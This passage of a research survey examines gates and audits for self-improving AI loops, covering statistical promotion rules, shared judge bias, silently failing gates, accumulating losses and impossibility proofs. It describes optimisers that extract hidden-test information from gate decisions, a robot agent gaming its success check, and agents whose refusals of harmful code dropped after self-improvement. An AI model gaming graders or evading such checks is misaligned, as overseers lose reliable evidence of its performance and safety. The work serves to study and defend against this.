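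The number of tasks matters more. Detecting a gain of one point in the tenth round, after two promotions, would take about 41,000 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500. If the candidate and the current system got different results on 10% of those, or 50 tasks, the candidate would have to win 46 of them. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, 10% is about nine tasks, too few for the candidate to pass even in round 1. Most agent benchmarks are therefore far too small for this kind of guarantee, unless a change makes a very large difference.

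Much of this strictness seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues describe an optimiser that defeats a more lenient gate using only the gate's decisions. It makes a series of tiny real improvements and attaches a different useless quirk to each. When the gate accepts one, the optimiser learns that the hidden tasks happen to favour that quirk. After enough acceptances, it proposes all the favoured quirks together, with no real improvement, and the gate accepts them. This repeats the coin-toss experiment with yes-or-no answers. The proof applies to a simplified model and one class of gates, and it assumes an optimiser designed to cheat. Within that class, REUSE's allowance for past promotions is close to the minimum.

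### The land-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in the forest-cover experiment described earlier. They ran each rule 30 times at each hidden-set size, with 200 rounds per run. *Best-of-K* promotes the highest-scoring candidate if it beats the incumbent. The *PACE-style* rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, without the early stopping in ZayxShawn's original. The *Bonferroni-style* rule divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, similar to the approach in Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines. Under all three rules, the optimiser sees its scores on the hidden set.

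| Rule | Hidden examples | Final true gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Best-of-K | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
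| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE made no false promotions and reached the same final gain as best-of-K. At 2,000 examples, it also found more improvements than the Bonferroni-style rule, which is odd because a stricter test should not find more. The Bonferroni-style rule allows each comparison an error probability of about 3 in 100,000, while REUSE allows only 2 in a billion in the worked example.

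This is probably because REUSE also searched differently. Its optimiser collected changes in a draft, tested the draft on the 20,000 development examples, and only occasionally submitted it to the hidden set. In ten separate runs with the default settings, REUSE used the hidden set about four times per run. If only one candidate at a time goes to the hidden set and only those submissions count as rounds, the fourth submission after two promotions still gets 7 in 100,000. A draft can also combine several small improvements into one that is large enough to detect.

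A variant without the draft supports this reading. It tested one candidate on the hidden set in every round and made only 1.0 promotion per run at 2,000 examples and 3.3 at 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. None of these promotions was false either, so the error control doesn't depend on the draft, but the good final scores apparently do. Auditors can therefore benefit from doing most of the filtering on development data and keeping the hidden tasks for a few well-prepared candidates.

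Four runs that gained between 9.67 and 10.80 points also raised the average at 2,000 examples to 7.02 points; the other 26 averaged 6.54. In run-by-run comparisons with best-of-K, REUSE ended higher in 13 cases, lower in 14 and equal in three. The comparison used a single classification task, so nobody knows yet whether the result holds for coding agents, whose tasks are fewer and much more expensive to run.

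### When a false promotion does harm

Best-of-K made 75 false promotions out of 390 at 2,000 examples, but they did not hurt its final result. The worst one lowered performance by 0.89 points, and 200 rounds left plenty of time to recover. The changes were also easy to reverse because they were to settings such as the learning rate or the choice of input columns.

In another experiment at 10,000 examples, Sun and colleagues shrank the development set to 500 examples and lowered its pass mark so that more bad candidates would reach the gate. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement when it used its hidden test, but made six false promotions in ten runs without it. Again, the final gains with and without the hidden test did not differ significantly.

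ZayxShawn got a similar result in one experiment and a worse one in another. Each run began with a harmful instruction in the prompt, and removing it was the only large improvement available. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 42% of the changes accepted by the keep-if-higher rule were false promotions and 33% lowered accuracy, but the final gain was 0.57, the same as with PACE. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the keep-if-higher rule gained 0.54 on average and PACE gained 0.74, though five runs per rule are too few to establish that difference. The keep-if-higher results also varied much more (a standard deviation of 0.30, against 0.04 for PACE) because a few harmful changes caused large drops in some runs.

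False promotions therefore seem fairly harmless as long as each one is small and real improvements keep coming. They do more damage once the real improvements run out, because nothing is left to offset the bad changes. ZayxShawn's smallest model lost 4.9 points this way.

Neither experiment covers changes to the improver itself, where a fault can also spoil later proposals. The final scores also don't show how a useless change affects anything the tasks don't measure. Best-of-K made about four times as many promotions as REUSE at 2,000 examples for the same gain. In a coding agent, each extra promotion would add code that someone has to maintain and that could fail in situations the test doesn't cover.

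False promotions also matter to anyone reporting how much a system has improved. REUSE keeps a certificate, a lower limit on the total gain, hidden from the optimiser. A direct comparison of the final version with the starting one certified an average gain of 3.10 points at 2,000 examples, when the true gain was 7.02. At 10,000 examples, it certified 5.33 points, when the true gain was 7.19. The certified figure never exceeded the measured gain in the 60 runs. Best-of-K provides no such limit, and its hidden-set score overstated the final gain by 0.43 points at 2,000 examples.

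### How much overfitting happens in practice

An overstatement of 0.43 points is small for a process that could score up to 1,600 candidates on the same examples and showed the optimiser every score. This result is consistent with older evidence. In the Kaggle contest on which Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder, the public scores mostly stayed within the range explained by chance, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. Sun and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues (2019), Roelofs and colleagues (2019) and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) for the general finding that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. The two 2019 studies concern Kaggle and ImageNet, a long-used benchmark of labelled photographs.

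Worst-case theory has to allow for an optimiser that sets out to extract information from the test, but people in a competition, and language models that adjust a classifier, mostly propose changes they have some reason to expect to work. Their versions also share most of their errors, so the difference between two scores is less noisy than the null model assumes. Dwork and colleagues give another reason to expect less overfitting than in the worst case: a result with a short description can't contain much information about the test set. A change to two settings of a classifier has a very short description, but a rewrite of an agent's whole code base has a longer one and leaves much more room for overfitting.

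The PACE-style rule is a simple safeguard that controls the error only for each candidate separately. ZayxShawn treats adaptation as something to check by experiment, not as covered by the theorem. Under these ordinary conditions, even with the rule's scores revealed, only four of its 193 promotions at 2,000 examples were false. But each of the four occurred in a different run, so 13% of the 30 runs contained a false promotion, although each test had an error rate of only 5%.

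A paired test of this kind is probably enough for changes that are easy to undo, especially if the gate also keeps its scores secret. ZayxShawn tried a stricter correction across rounds and found that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. A limit on the whole run makes more sense for changes to the improver, changes that are hard to undo, and published claims about progress, but it requires thousands of hidden tasks, which few agent benchmarks have.

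An auditor can estimate how much a particular loop overfits. Chen and colleagues suggest running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that can't help, and measuring how far its score still rises. The auditor can also set aside a second hidden set that plays no part in any decision, and compare the final version's gains on the two sets. If a poor result on the second set leads someone to change the gate and start again, its results are now influencing the search too.

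## When the auditor makes the same mistakes as the system

A second hidden test set exposes gains that came from luck, because luck does not carry over to new tasks, but it can miss gains that came from a flaw the audit's grader shares. Suppose the language model that scores answers during the search gives longer ones higher scores. The loop then learns to write longer answers, and an audit on secret new tasks also shows an improvement if its grader has the same bias.

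Graders written in ordinary code can have this problem too. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that kept a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds the robot never succeeded at its target task. The program that decided whether the robot had reached its goal used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

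### How much a shared bias adds to the audited gain

Chen and colleagues calculate the size of the error with a simple model.

1. The development score of a version is its true performance, plus a bias b, plus random noise. The bias is the amount by which the judge systematically overrates that version.
2. The audit score is the true performance, plus λ times the same bias, plus errors that average out to zero. The shared fraction λ is 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way, and 0 if the audit's errors have nothing to do with b.
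3. The gain is the final version's score minus the starting version's. The expected audited gain therefore differs from the true gain by λ times the growth of b.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and each of ten accepted changes raises the bias by 0.02. The bias grows by 0.20, so the audit overstates the gain by 0.10. Even if the system does not improve, its audit score rises by 0.10, and its development score rises by 0.20 plus whatever lucky selection adds.

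A constant bias cancels when the gate compares two versions, but a growing one can hide a regression. With these numbers, each change could lower true performance by 0.01 without changing the audit score, so the system could be 0.10 worse after ten rounds. Adding hidden tasks would not help, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Close agreement between the development and audit scores does not show that the audit is unbiased either, because a λ of 1 also produces it.

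Real graders will fit this model only roughly, since it assumes a common scale and a fixed shared fraction. Estimating λ requires a third grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias, because the two scores alone don't determine it.

### A model that trains on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far such a bias can grow by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgements of school mathematics problems.

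1. The model wrote four answers to each question.
2. The same model judged each answer, without a correct one to compare it with.
3. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.
4. Zhou compared the final answers with the correct ones, which neither the model nor the judge ever saw.

Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers does not alone explain why it accepted them. They were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

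Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run that Zhou calls the most conservative of the three. The last column divides the rise in each judge's share by the rise for the model's own judge, as a rough estimate of λ.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise relative to the own judge |
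|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimous | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.45 |

Judges from other developers also accepted a growing share of wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for the larger Qwen models. Gemma's increase probably understates the problem, because Gemma already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers at the start and had little room to rise. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers.

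Using the three judges together as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the three, rose from 56% to 85%.

A loop that only selects, without training anything, can have the same problem. In a programming experiment, Zhou generated 16 programs for each problem and picked one that the judge accepted. Choosing from 16 programs instead of one widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. An agent that edits its own harness and keeps whatever a judge accepts is therefore exposed to this problem too.

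The mathematics result is close to a worst case, since Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 0.09. So the danger is greatest for systems that still fail often, which are also the ones people most want to improve. When Gemma served as both model and judge, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

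### Making the judge answer first

A judge told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the displayed one, it accepted only 1.2%. It could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, so the displayed answer had been misleading it. Zhou also repeated the training with a judge that never saw the answer while solving the problem, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

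This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. In the programming experiment, the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and answering first widened its gap from 0.59 to 0.64, while a larger judge's gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.23. The remedy also requires a final answer that a program can compare exactly, and it works less well if the judge and the system tend to make the same mistakes when solving a problem separately.

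### Verifier strength

An auditor can measure how good a verifier is before relying on it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) defines *verifier strength* as the Matthews correlation between a verifier's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same attempts. The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. Accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of attempts are good, a verifier that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a strength of zero.

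Researchers tested a language-model judge on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. They compared its verdicts mainly with those of a program that checked whether the booking database ended up in the right state.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference passes | 30 | 8 |
| Reference fails | 4 | 38 |

The strength is (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42), or 0.70. But the 80 attempts cover only 20 tasks, and the judge tended to repeat its mistakes within a task. All four wrong passes came from one task and all eight wrong failures from two. The 95% interval is therefore wide, from 0.36 to 1.00.

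Two verifiers of equal strength can still make different errors. Another automatic check, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had a strength of 0.67 but passed 21% of the failed attempts, while the judge passed 10%. Wrong passes let regressions through, so Wang and Qi advise limiting them separately. To show that a verifier passes at most 5% of failures, an auditor needs to test it on about 59 different failed tasks and find no wrong passes.

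Wang and Qi also weakened a perfect verifier by flipping some of its verdicts at random. The selected changes got worse as more verdicts were flipped, but with 20 test tasks the trend was not statistically significant, and it did not appear on a second set of tasks. Random flips are also a mild test, because a search can't exploit them the way it can exploit a systematic preference.

A judge's strength can also fall while a loop runs. In Zhou's figures, converted to this measure, the strength of the model's own judge fell from about 0.28 before training to about 0.09 after. A measurement on the first round's outputs would have been out of date by the end. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a judge against a reference on outputs produced after optimisation.

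### Gates that fail without an error message

A gate can become completely ineffective and still appear to work. Wang and Qi found this in their own platform, where a language model judge scores the variety of a data set before the platform uses it to train an agent. The judge is supposed to reward a wide range of starting tasks and penalise a set dominated by a few. Its prompt even includes the most common task's share as a number.

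In the deployed setting, the judge's score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task made up a third of the data or more than four fifths. The paper calls a configuration collapsed if the score stays the same at all four levels of imbalance tested. Nine of 37 configurations collapsed, none with an error message. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and the two larger ones did react to the imbalance on identical inputs. The paper's summary goes too far in saying the judge gave the same score "no matter what it was shown", since the score did change when the number of different tasks changed.

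Wang and Qi recommend two cheap tests.

- **Delete the signal.** Remove every trace of the property that the gate should judge, and see whether the score changes. This took them 40 calls to the judge. They advise repeating it whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes.
- **Check the guarantees.** For each technical setting that the gate relies on, send an input that would get a different answer if the system ignored the setting. Three of theirs failed. In one case, company software forwarded requests for a fixed output format but silently dropped the format.

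Replacing the general instruction with a specific rule fixed the gate: if the most common task makes up more than 50% of the data, score at most 0.10. The judge followed this rule in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the old wording. Since the prompt already contained the percentage, a line of ordinary code could have applied the rule without a language model.

A gate can also fail because of the system it tests. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) let a model that detects faked medical images improve itself by collecting written advice and building its own analysis tools. Each change had to pass two comparisons with the current version. It could not reduce the number of correct verdicts on the latest 40 training images, and it could reduce it by at most one on 100 separate validation images.

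In round 10 of one run, the gate admitted seven changes that were each harmless alone but together made the system far too ready to classify images as authentic. It recognised 94% of authentic images but only 72% of fakes, although its overall accuracy of 83% looked acceptable. In every later test, the system scored near zero on the validation images both with and without the proposed change, so the gate could no longer tell good changes from bad ones. The system did not recover in the remaining ten rounds. A fault in the test itself may have contributed, because random guessing between two answers would score far above zero, and the near-zero scores don't fit the 83% accuracy.

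A separate programming error, which put two arguments in the wrong order, disabled the gate for a whole batch of runs. Both versions tied every time, and the gate counted a tie as a pass. SEAL and Regimes also accept ties, so the same error would disable their gates. A gate that requires proven improvement would have rejected everything, and someone would soon have noticed that the loop had stopped.

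Chen and Feng attribute a loss of 17.5 percentage points to this error, because the same configuration reached 87.0% with a working gate and 69.5% without one. But two repeats with the working gate and different training images reached 76.5% and 74.5%. Compared with the average of the three runs with a working gate, the loss is about 10 points.

Their safeguard is a health check in which the current version, run inside the test, must reproduce at least 70% of the verdicts already known to be correct in that round. If it doesn't, the system ignores the test and accepts proposals as long as they run without crashing, though it later removes advice with a poor record. Wang and Qi's platform takes the safer course of blocking any unattended change if it lacks a measured verifier or if nobody has kept the old version.

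### Ways to get evidence without the shared bias

The most direct remedy is to judge what the system did rather than what it wrote. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a customer-service model at a food-delivery company. In a simulated conversation, a program checks the business records to see whether the model actually issued a refund or cancelled an order. But the records don't show whether the model explained the decision properly, and no verifier can certify a whole conversation as correct.

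Jiang and colleagues therefore combine several kinds of evidence. A stronger model from outside the company inspects real conversations, and a further review confirms each failure before the model being improved learns from it. The team then tests the new version in a simulation, which it builds from the latest company rules and leaves unchanged afterwards. If the new version does at least as well as the deployed one, the team compares the two with live customers, and a person approves the release.

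Over five rounds, the share of conversations that the inspection marked as bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model the system was meant to replace. Accuracy in the simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. The outside model's inspection also supplies the failures and corrections that the system trains on, so some of the larger improvement in the inspection results may reflect that model's preferences. Customer satisfaction is better evidence because it does not depend on the inspector. It rose from 4.6 points below the commercial model's to 1.7 points above.

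When a task has no grader, a coding agent can write one, as in Veritas. Zhang and colleagues had the agent write the graders before any attempt at the task existed, so it could not fit a grader to a particular attempt. They measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers had designed the method on those tasks. It scored lower on two benchmarks they added later, with 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on a scientific computing benchmark.

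The generated graders mostly erred by rejecting correct work rather than accepting faulty work, but their agreement could be lower inside a self-improvement loop. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues tested them on the correct fix, an empty fix, and the correct fix with a line missing. A search against the grader would look for wrong fixes that are much harder to spot.

An evaluator that changes during the search needs a fixed reference. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of human or objective verdicts. Evaluators that review papers are tested against past acceptance decisions, and those that grade proofs are tested against the marks people gave to olympiad solutions. When an evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on it, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

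Controlling the evaluator's quality on the fixed set doesn't necessarily control it on the new papers and proofs that the system writes. Three graders, one of them the system's own, gave the system's mathematical proofs an average score of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for proofs from a prover that people had designed. Without the system's own grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The apparent advantage came entirely from the grader that had developed alongside the prover, and even the larger difference is within the margin of error.

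A fixed set can also miss a bias that appears only on machine-written work. A reviewer from the comparison method accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The Red Queen system counters this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched 80% of the human decisions. But equal rates are only correct if the papers are equally good, which nobody had established.

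### Tasks without an unbiased reference

For some tasks, an auditor can get a reference by running a program or looking up a known answer. For others, a reference exists only for old examples or for part of the task.

| Task | Available reference | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | the correct final answer | whether the reasoning is sound |
| Software repair | tests run in a clean environment | requirements that no test covers |
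| Detecting faked images | images known to be real or fake | new kinds of fakes |
| Customer service | business records | advice, explanations and tone |
| Written mathematical proofs | human marks on earlier proofs | the marks for new proofs |
| Research papers | past acceptance decisions | whether a new paper is right or important |

Research papers are the hardest case in the table because past decisions about them are disputable opinions. Four automated reviewers accepted 5%, 31%, 40% and 86% of the papers by the best writer in the Red Queen study. All four accepted more of its papers than of the comparison writer's, but a shared preference would also produce that agreement.

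Chen and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts with measured agreement could serve as a reference for such work. Such a panel is expensive, and in their census of published studies, only one of 25 in open or mixed domains relied on human raters alone for its audit. People can also share the bias. Zhou cites earlier research in which people and models sometimes preferred a convincing answer to a correct one, and training on human approval taught models to mislead their evaluators. An expert who works out the answer before reading the system's should be harder to mislead, though Zhou tested this only with language models.

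Where even experts can't settle the question, an auditor can test a related task that has a clear answer. In MASS, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues review, a single model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from language-model judges rose, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. The flat results are a good reason not to accept the improvement on the judges' scores alone, though they don't prove it was false, because the tasks were different.

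## Losses that a fixed audit cannot detect

Even an audit with an accurate grader can approve a change that makes a system worse. Guo and colleagues saw this in a longer run of SEAL, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote programs for Breakout. The gate accepted two early programs and rejected all 19 later candidates. The second accepted program did better than the first in the audit but worse in the final evaluation, which the gate did not use.

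| Program | Audit score | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First accepted | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| Second accepted | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| The 19 rejected candidates | 5.7 to 8.0 | not reported |

### How an audit can rank two versions wrongly

Luck may explain part of the reversal, because both scores are averages over a limited number of games. The audit can also leave out a situation that matters. Suppose one game in five starts with a very fast ball. The old program scores 18 in every game, while the new one scores 20 in ordinary games but only 2 with a fast ball. The new program's true average is 16.4, yet it wins by 20 to 18 in an audit without fast balls. SEAL plays each hidden game several times, which reduces the effect of luck but adds no new situations.

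Running both programs in many more games like those in the audit would help show which explanation is right. If the second program's lead disappeared, it was probably luck. If the lead remained, the audit games must differ from the final evaluation in some way that affects the result. Guo and colleagues don't report such a test. They call the audit a "finite-sample proxy" and claim only that it reduces large regressions, not that performance rises with every accepted change.

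A wrong ranking also affects later rounds. Once the second program was the incumbent, a candidate identical to the first would have scored about 1.5 points too low. SEAL would have rejected it and kept the worse program unless the allowance was at least 11% of the incumbent's score.

Most of the 19 rejections were probably correct, though, since those candidates scored only 40% to 56% as much as the incumbent. The run stayed at 13.8 in the final evaluation, slightly above the same model's unprotected run, which ended at 12.2.

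### How tolerated losses add up

Performance can also decline when the audit measures every version perfectly, because the small losses that SEAL tolerates can accumulate from one incumbent to the next. The table shows how large the total loss could become. Its figures are calculated from the rule, and Guo and colleagues observed no such run.

| Loss allowed each time | Score left after 10 such losses | After 50 | After 100 |
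|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |

These are worst cases, because real candidates sometimes improve and rarely lose exactly the permitted amount. A smaller allowance slows the decline but does not stop it.

An allowance of zero would stop it, but noise makes that rule hard to satisfy, because any change that affects a case can turn a correct answer into a wrong one by chance. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 cases right and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong when it runs again. An equally good candidate would then pass with an allowance of zero only 37% of the time. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns agents in credit processing, lets a candidate get up to 0.5% of the previously correct cases wrong. Its gate also requires a statistically significant reduction in the type of error that prompted the change,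 so a candidate can't pass just by keeping new errors few.

*GRASP* (2026) describes a stricter gate for agents that write their own skills. It tests each candidate skill on a mix of tasks the agent previously failed and tasks it previously completed. The candidate must produce a net improvement and may not break more of the completed tasks than a baseline count. If the best candidate breaks any, the model tries to narrow the conditions under which the skill applies. But the gate draws its tasks from recent work, so it doesn't protect abilities that haven't come up lately.

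### Comparing with a fixed early version

Another way to stop the decline is to compare every candidate with the same early version. Each candidate must be at most a set amount worse than this reference version on every protected ability, after allowing for statistical error. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that, as long as the error margins hold, no protected ability can fall below the reference by more than that amount, however many updates are accepted.

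A fixed reference doesn't protect later gains. If a system improves from 14 points to 30, a candidate that scores 14 still passes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* simulated updates that improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing updates only with the initial version gave the worst results of all the policies that tested them, similar to those from approving every update. Comparing them with the last approved version gave the best average performance, although the same rule had failed when updates declined gradually.

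An auditor therefore has to occasionally replace the reference with a newer version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* treats this as a separate decision, with its own test that allows the new reference to be only slightly worse than the old one. The permitted losses then add up to a known total. Suppose candidates may lose 3 points against the reference, a new reference may lose 1 point against its predecessor, and the reference changes four times. The final version is at most 4 × 1 + 3 = 7 points below the original. If any accepted candidate could become the new reference without the stricter test, the limit would be 5 × 3 = 15 points.

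Recording the audit score of every accepted version also helps, because a slow decline would be obvious in the record even if every decision followed the rules. Chen and colleagues require such a record, on a fixed set of tasks, from anyone who claims that gains accumulated over several rounds.

Neither a fixed reference nor a complete record helps when people start using the system for different tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that gains add up while the tasks stay the same, provided that the combined error probability of all the steps stays small. It then adds a term for changes in the task mix, measured by total variation distance. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.02 can lower a version's average score by up to 0.02, even if nobody edits the system. Ten accepted edits worth at least 0.01 each guarantee a total gain of at least 0.10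 on the old tasks, but ten such shifts could lower the score by up to 0.20. An audit that still used the old tasks would show only the gain.

### A time limit that hides lost abilities

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which every accepted change raises the audit score and lowers the true score. This happens because the audit stops each task after a time limit, as nearly all audits do. It doesn't require luck, a biased grader or any attempt to cheat.

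In the six-task version, the original program solves every task, but always just after the time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one task but leaves it unable to solve another.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Solved in time | Solved at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 5 |
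| Update 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | fails | fails | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | fast | fast | fast | fails | fails | fails | 3 | 3 |

The gate's measurements are correct. A rule without any allowance would accept all three updates, because each gains a task and loses none within the time limit. Comparing with the original version wouldn't reveal the losses either, since the third update beats it by three tasks to zero. With more tasks, the same pattern could continue for any number of rounds until half of the abilities were gone.

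Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally repeating the audit with a much longer one. In the example, a long enough limit would give scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 and expose the decline. The longer audit would find one lost task after the first update and three after the third. An optimiser that learns when the long audits take place might adapt to the schedule, and nobody knows how fast the losses could then grow.

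Whether the updates are regressions depends on how people will use the system. If they need an answer within the time limit, the third update is the best version, because it gives three answers and the original gives none. The problem arises when the auditor sets a short limit to save money but users would be happy to wait longer. A coding agent could change this way by giving up early on difficult bugs.

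### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

A longer time limit would solve this example, but Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic gate that has to work for all possible programs can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise.

1. Take a current program p that stops and outputs 0, so its score is 0.
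2. Suppose there is a gate that always reaches a decision and accepts a candidate exactly when it scores higher than p.
3. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on q itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
4. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1.
5. If the gate accepts q, it has therefore accepted a program no better than p. If it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement. Either way, the gate in step 2 can't exist.

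A gate also cannot do the easier task of finding one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. The list could consist of copies of p and one candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and decides each case correctly with probability at least two thirds. Someone could then work through all its possible coin flips, calculate the probability that it accepts a candidate, and accept the candidate whenever that probability is at least one half. This would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the proof rules out.

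Hiding the gate's code makes it much harder for an optimiser to write q, which needs that code. But q exists whether or not anyone can write it, so a promise about all possible programs is still false. The protection may also weaken as the optimiser learns to predict the gate by observing its decisions.

Secrecy is more useful for REUSE, which guarantees only that false promotions are unlikely, than for a method whose guarantee covers every possible program.

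The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computer program. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. But this isn't evidence that people judge more reliably.

### What time limits and proofs can guarantee

A perfect gate is possible if the optimiser may make only a fixed number of proposals and each has limited time to be generated and to run. The gate can then try every proposal and pick one that beats the incumbent. It always finishes, and it never makes a mistake as measured by the time-limited score.

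The trick with q then fails. To finish its test, q would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the time limit for a single candidate, so q runs out of time and scores 0. Without the limit, q would reach the gate's rejection and output 1, so by the unlimited score the gate has still missed an improvement. The guarantee covers only what happens within the limit, which is also why it doesn't prevent the losses in the example with six tasks.

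To audit an agent that acts in an environment, the auditor needs a finite set of actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time at each step, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate exactly, as well as a limit on the number of steps. These conditions may hold in a simulated game, but they don't hold when the agent deals with real customers.

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, avoids time limits by demanding a proof that each change increases its expected utility. If its rules of proof are sound, every change it accepts is an improvement by its own definition of utility. But it has to miss some improvements, because not every true statement about programs has a proof.

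Suppose the current program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the unresolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program outputs 1 if it finds a counterexample, while the candidate outputs 1 immediately. The candidate is an improvement exactly if the conjecture is true, since the current program then searches forever and scores 0. A gate that requires proof can therefore accept the candidate only if someone proves the conjecture. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements, because no program can list all the true improvements, whereas a program can list everything that a fixed set of rules proves.

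A perfect gate would accept every good change and no bad ones. It is easy to meet either requirement alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Proof-based gates are useful because they accept at least some changes while still guaranteeing that they never accept a bad one.

### How much the worst case says about real loops

The impossibility theorem gives very little information about how often a real gate will err. A single program that defeats the gate is enough to prove it, even if no optimiser would write that program. Moser and colleagues describe their results as worst cases and acknowledge that, for a gate judging single candidates, the theorem nearly restates one that Henry Rice published in 1953. Computer scientists have known since then that no program can decide such questions for all other programs, yet software testing is still useful.

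The program q is also easy to avoid in most loops. An auditor can keep the gate's code on a separate system, set a time limit, and reject any candidate that contains a recognisable copy of the gate. Little is lost by this caution, since it rules out only a very odd kind of improvement. The theorem would matter more for a highly capable optimiser that had learned to predict the gate's decisions.

The time-limit example is the more useful result for today's loops. It doesn't require a hostile program, and it can occur even under the conditions that make a perfect gate possible. The example is artificial because every update trades a slow success for a fast one, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not that it is common. In a real case, the long SEAL run, the audit score rose while performance fell, but only for one accepted change and possibly by chance.

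### Agents that become less safe as they improve

There is much more evidence of losses in properties that the task score does not measure at all. The most studied example is whether an agent refuses harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm of this kind.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that seemed useful. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, which means many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce the harmful result.

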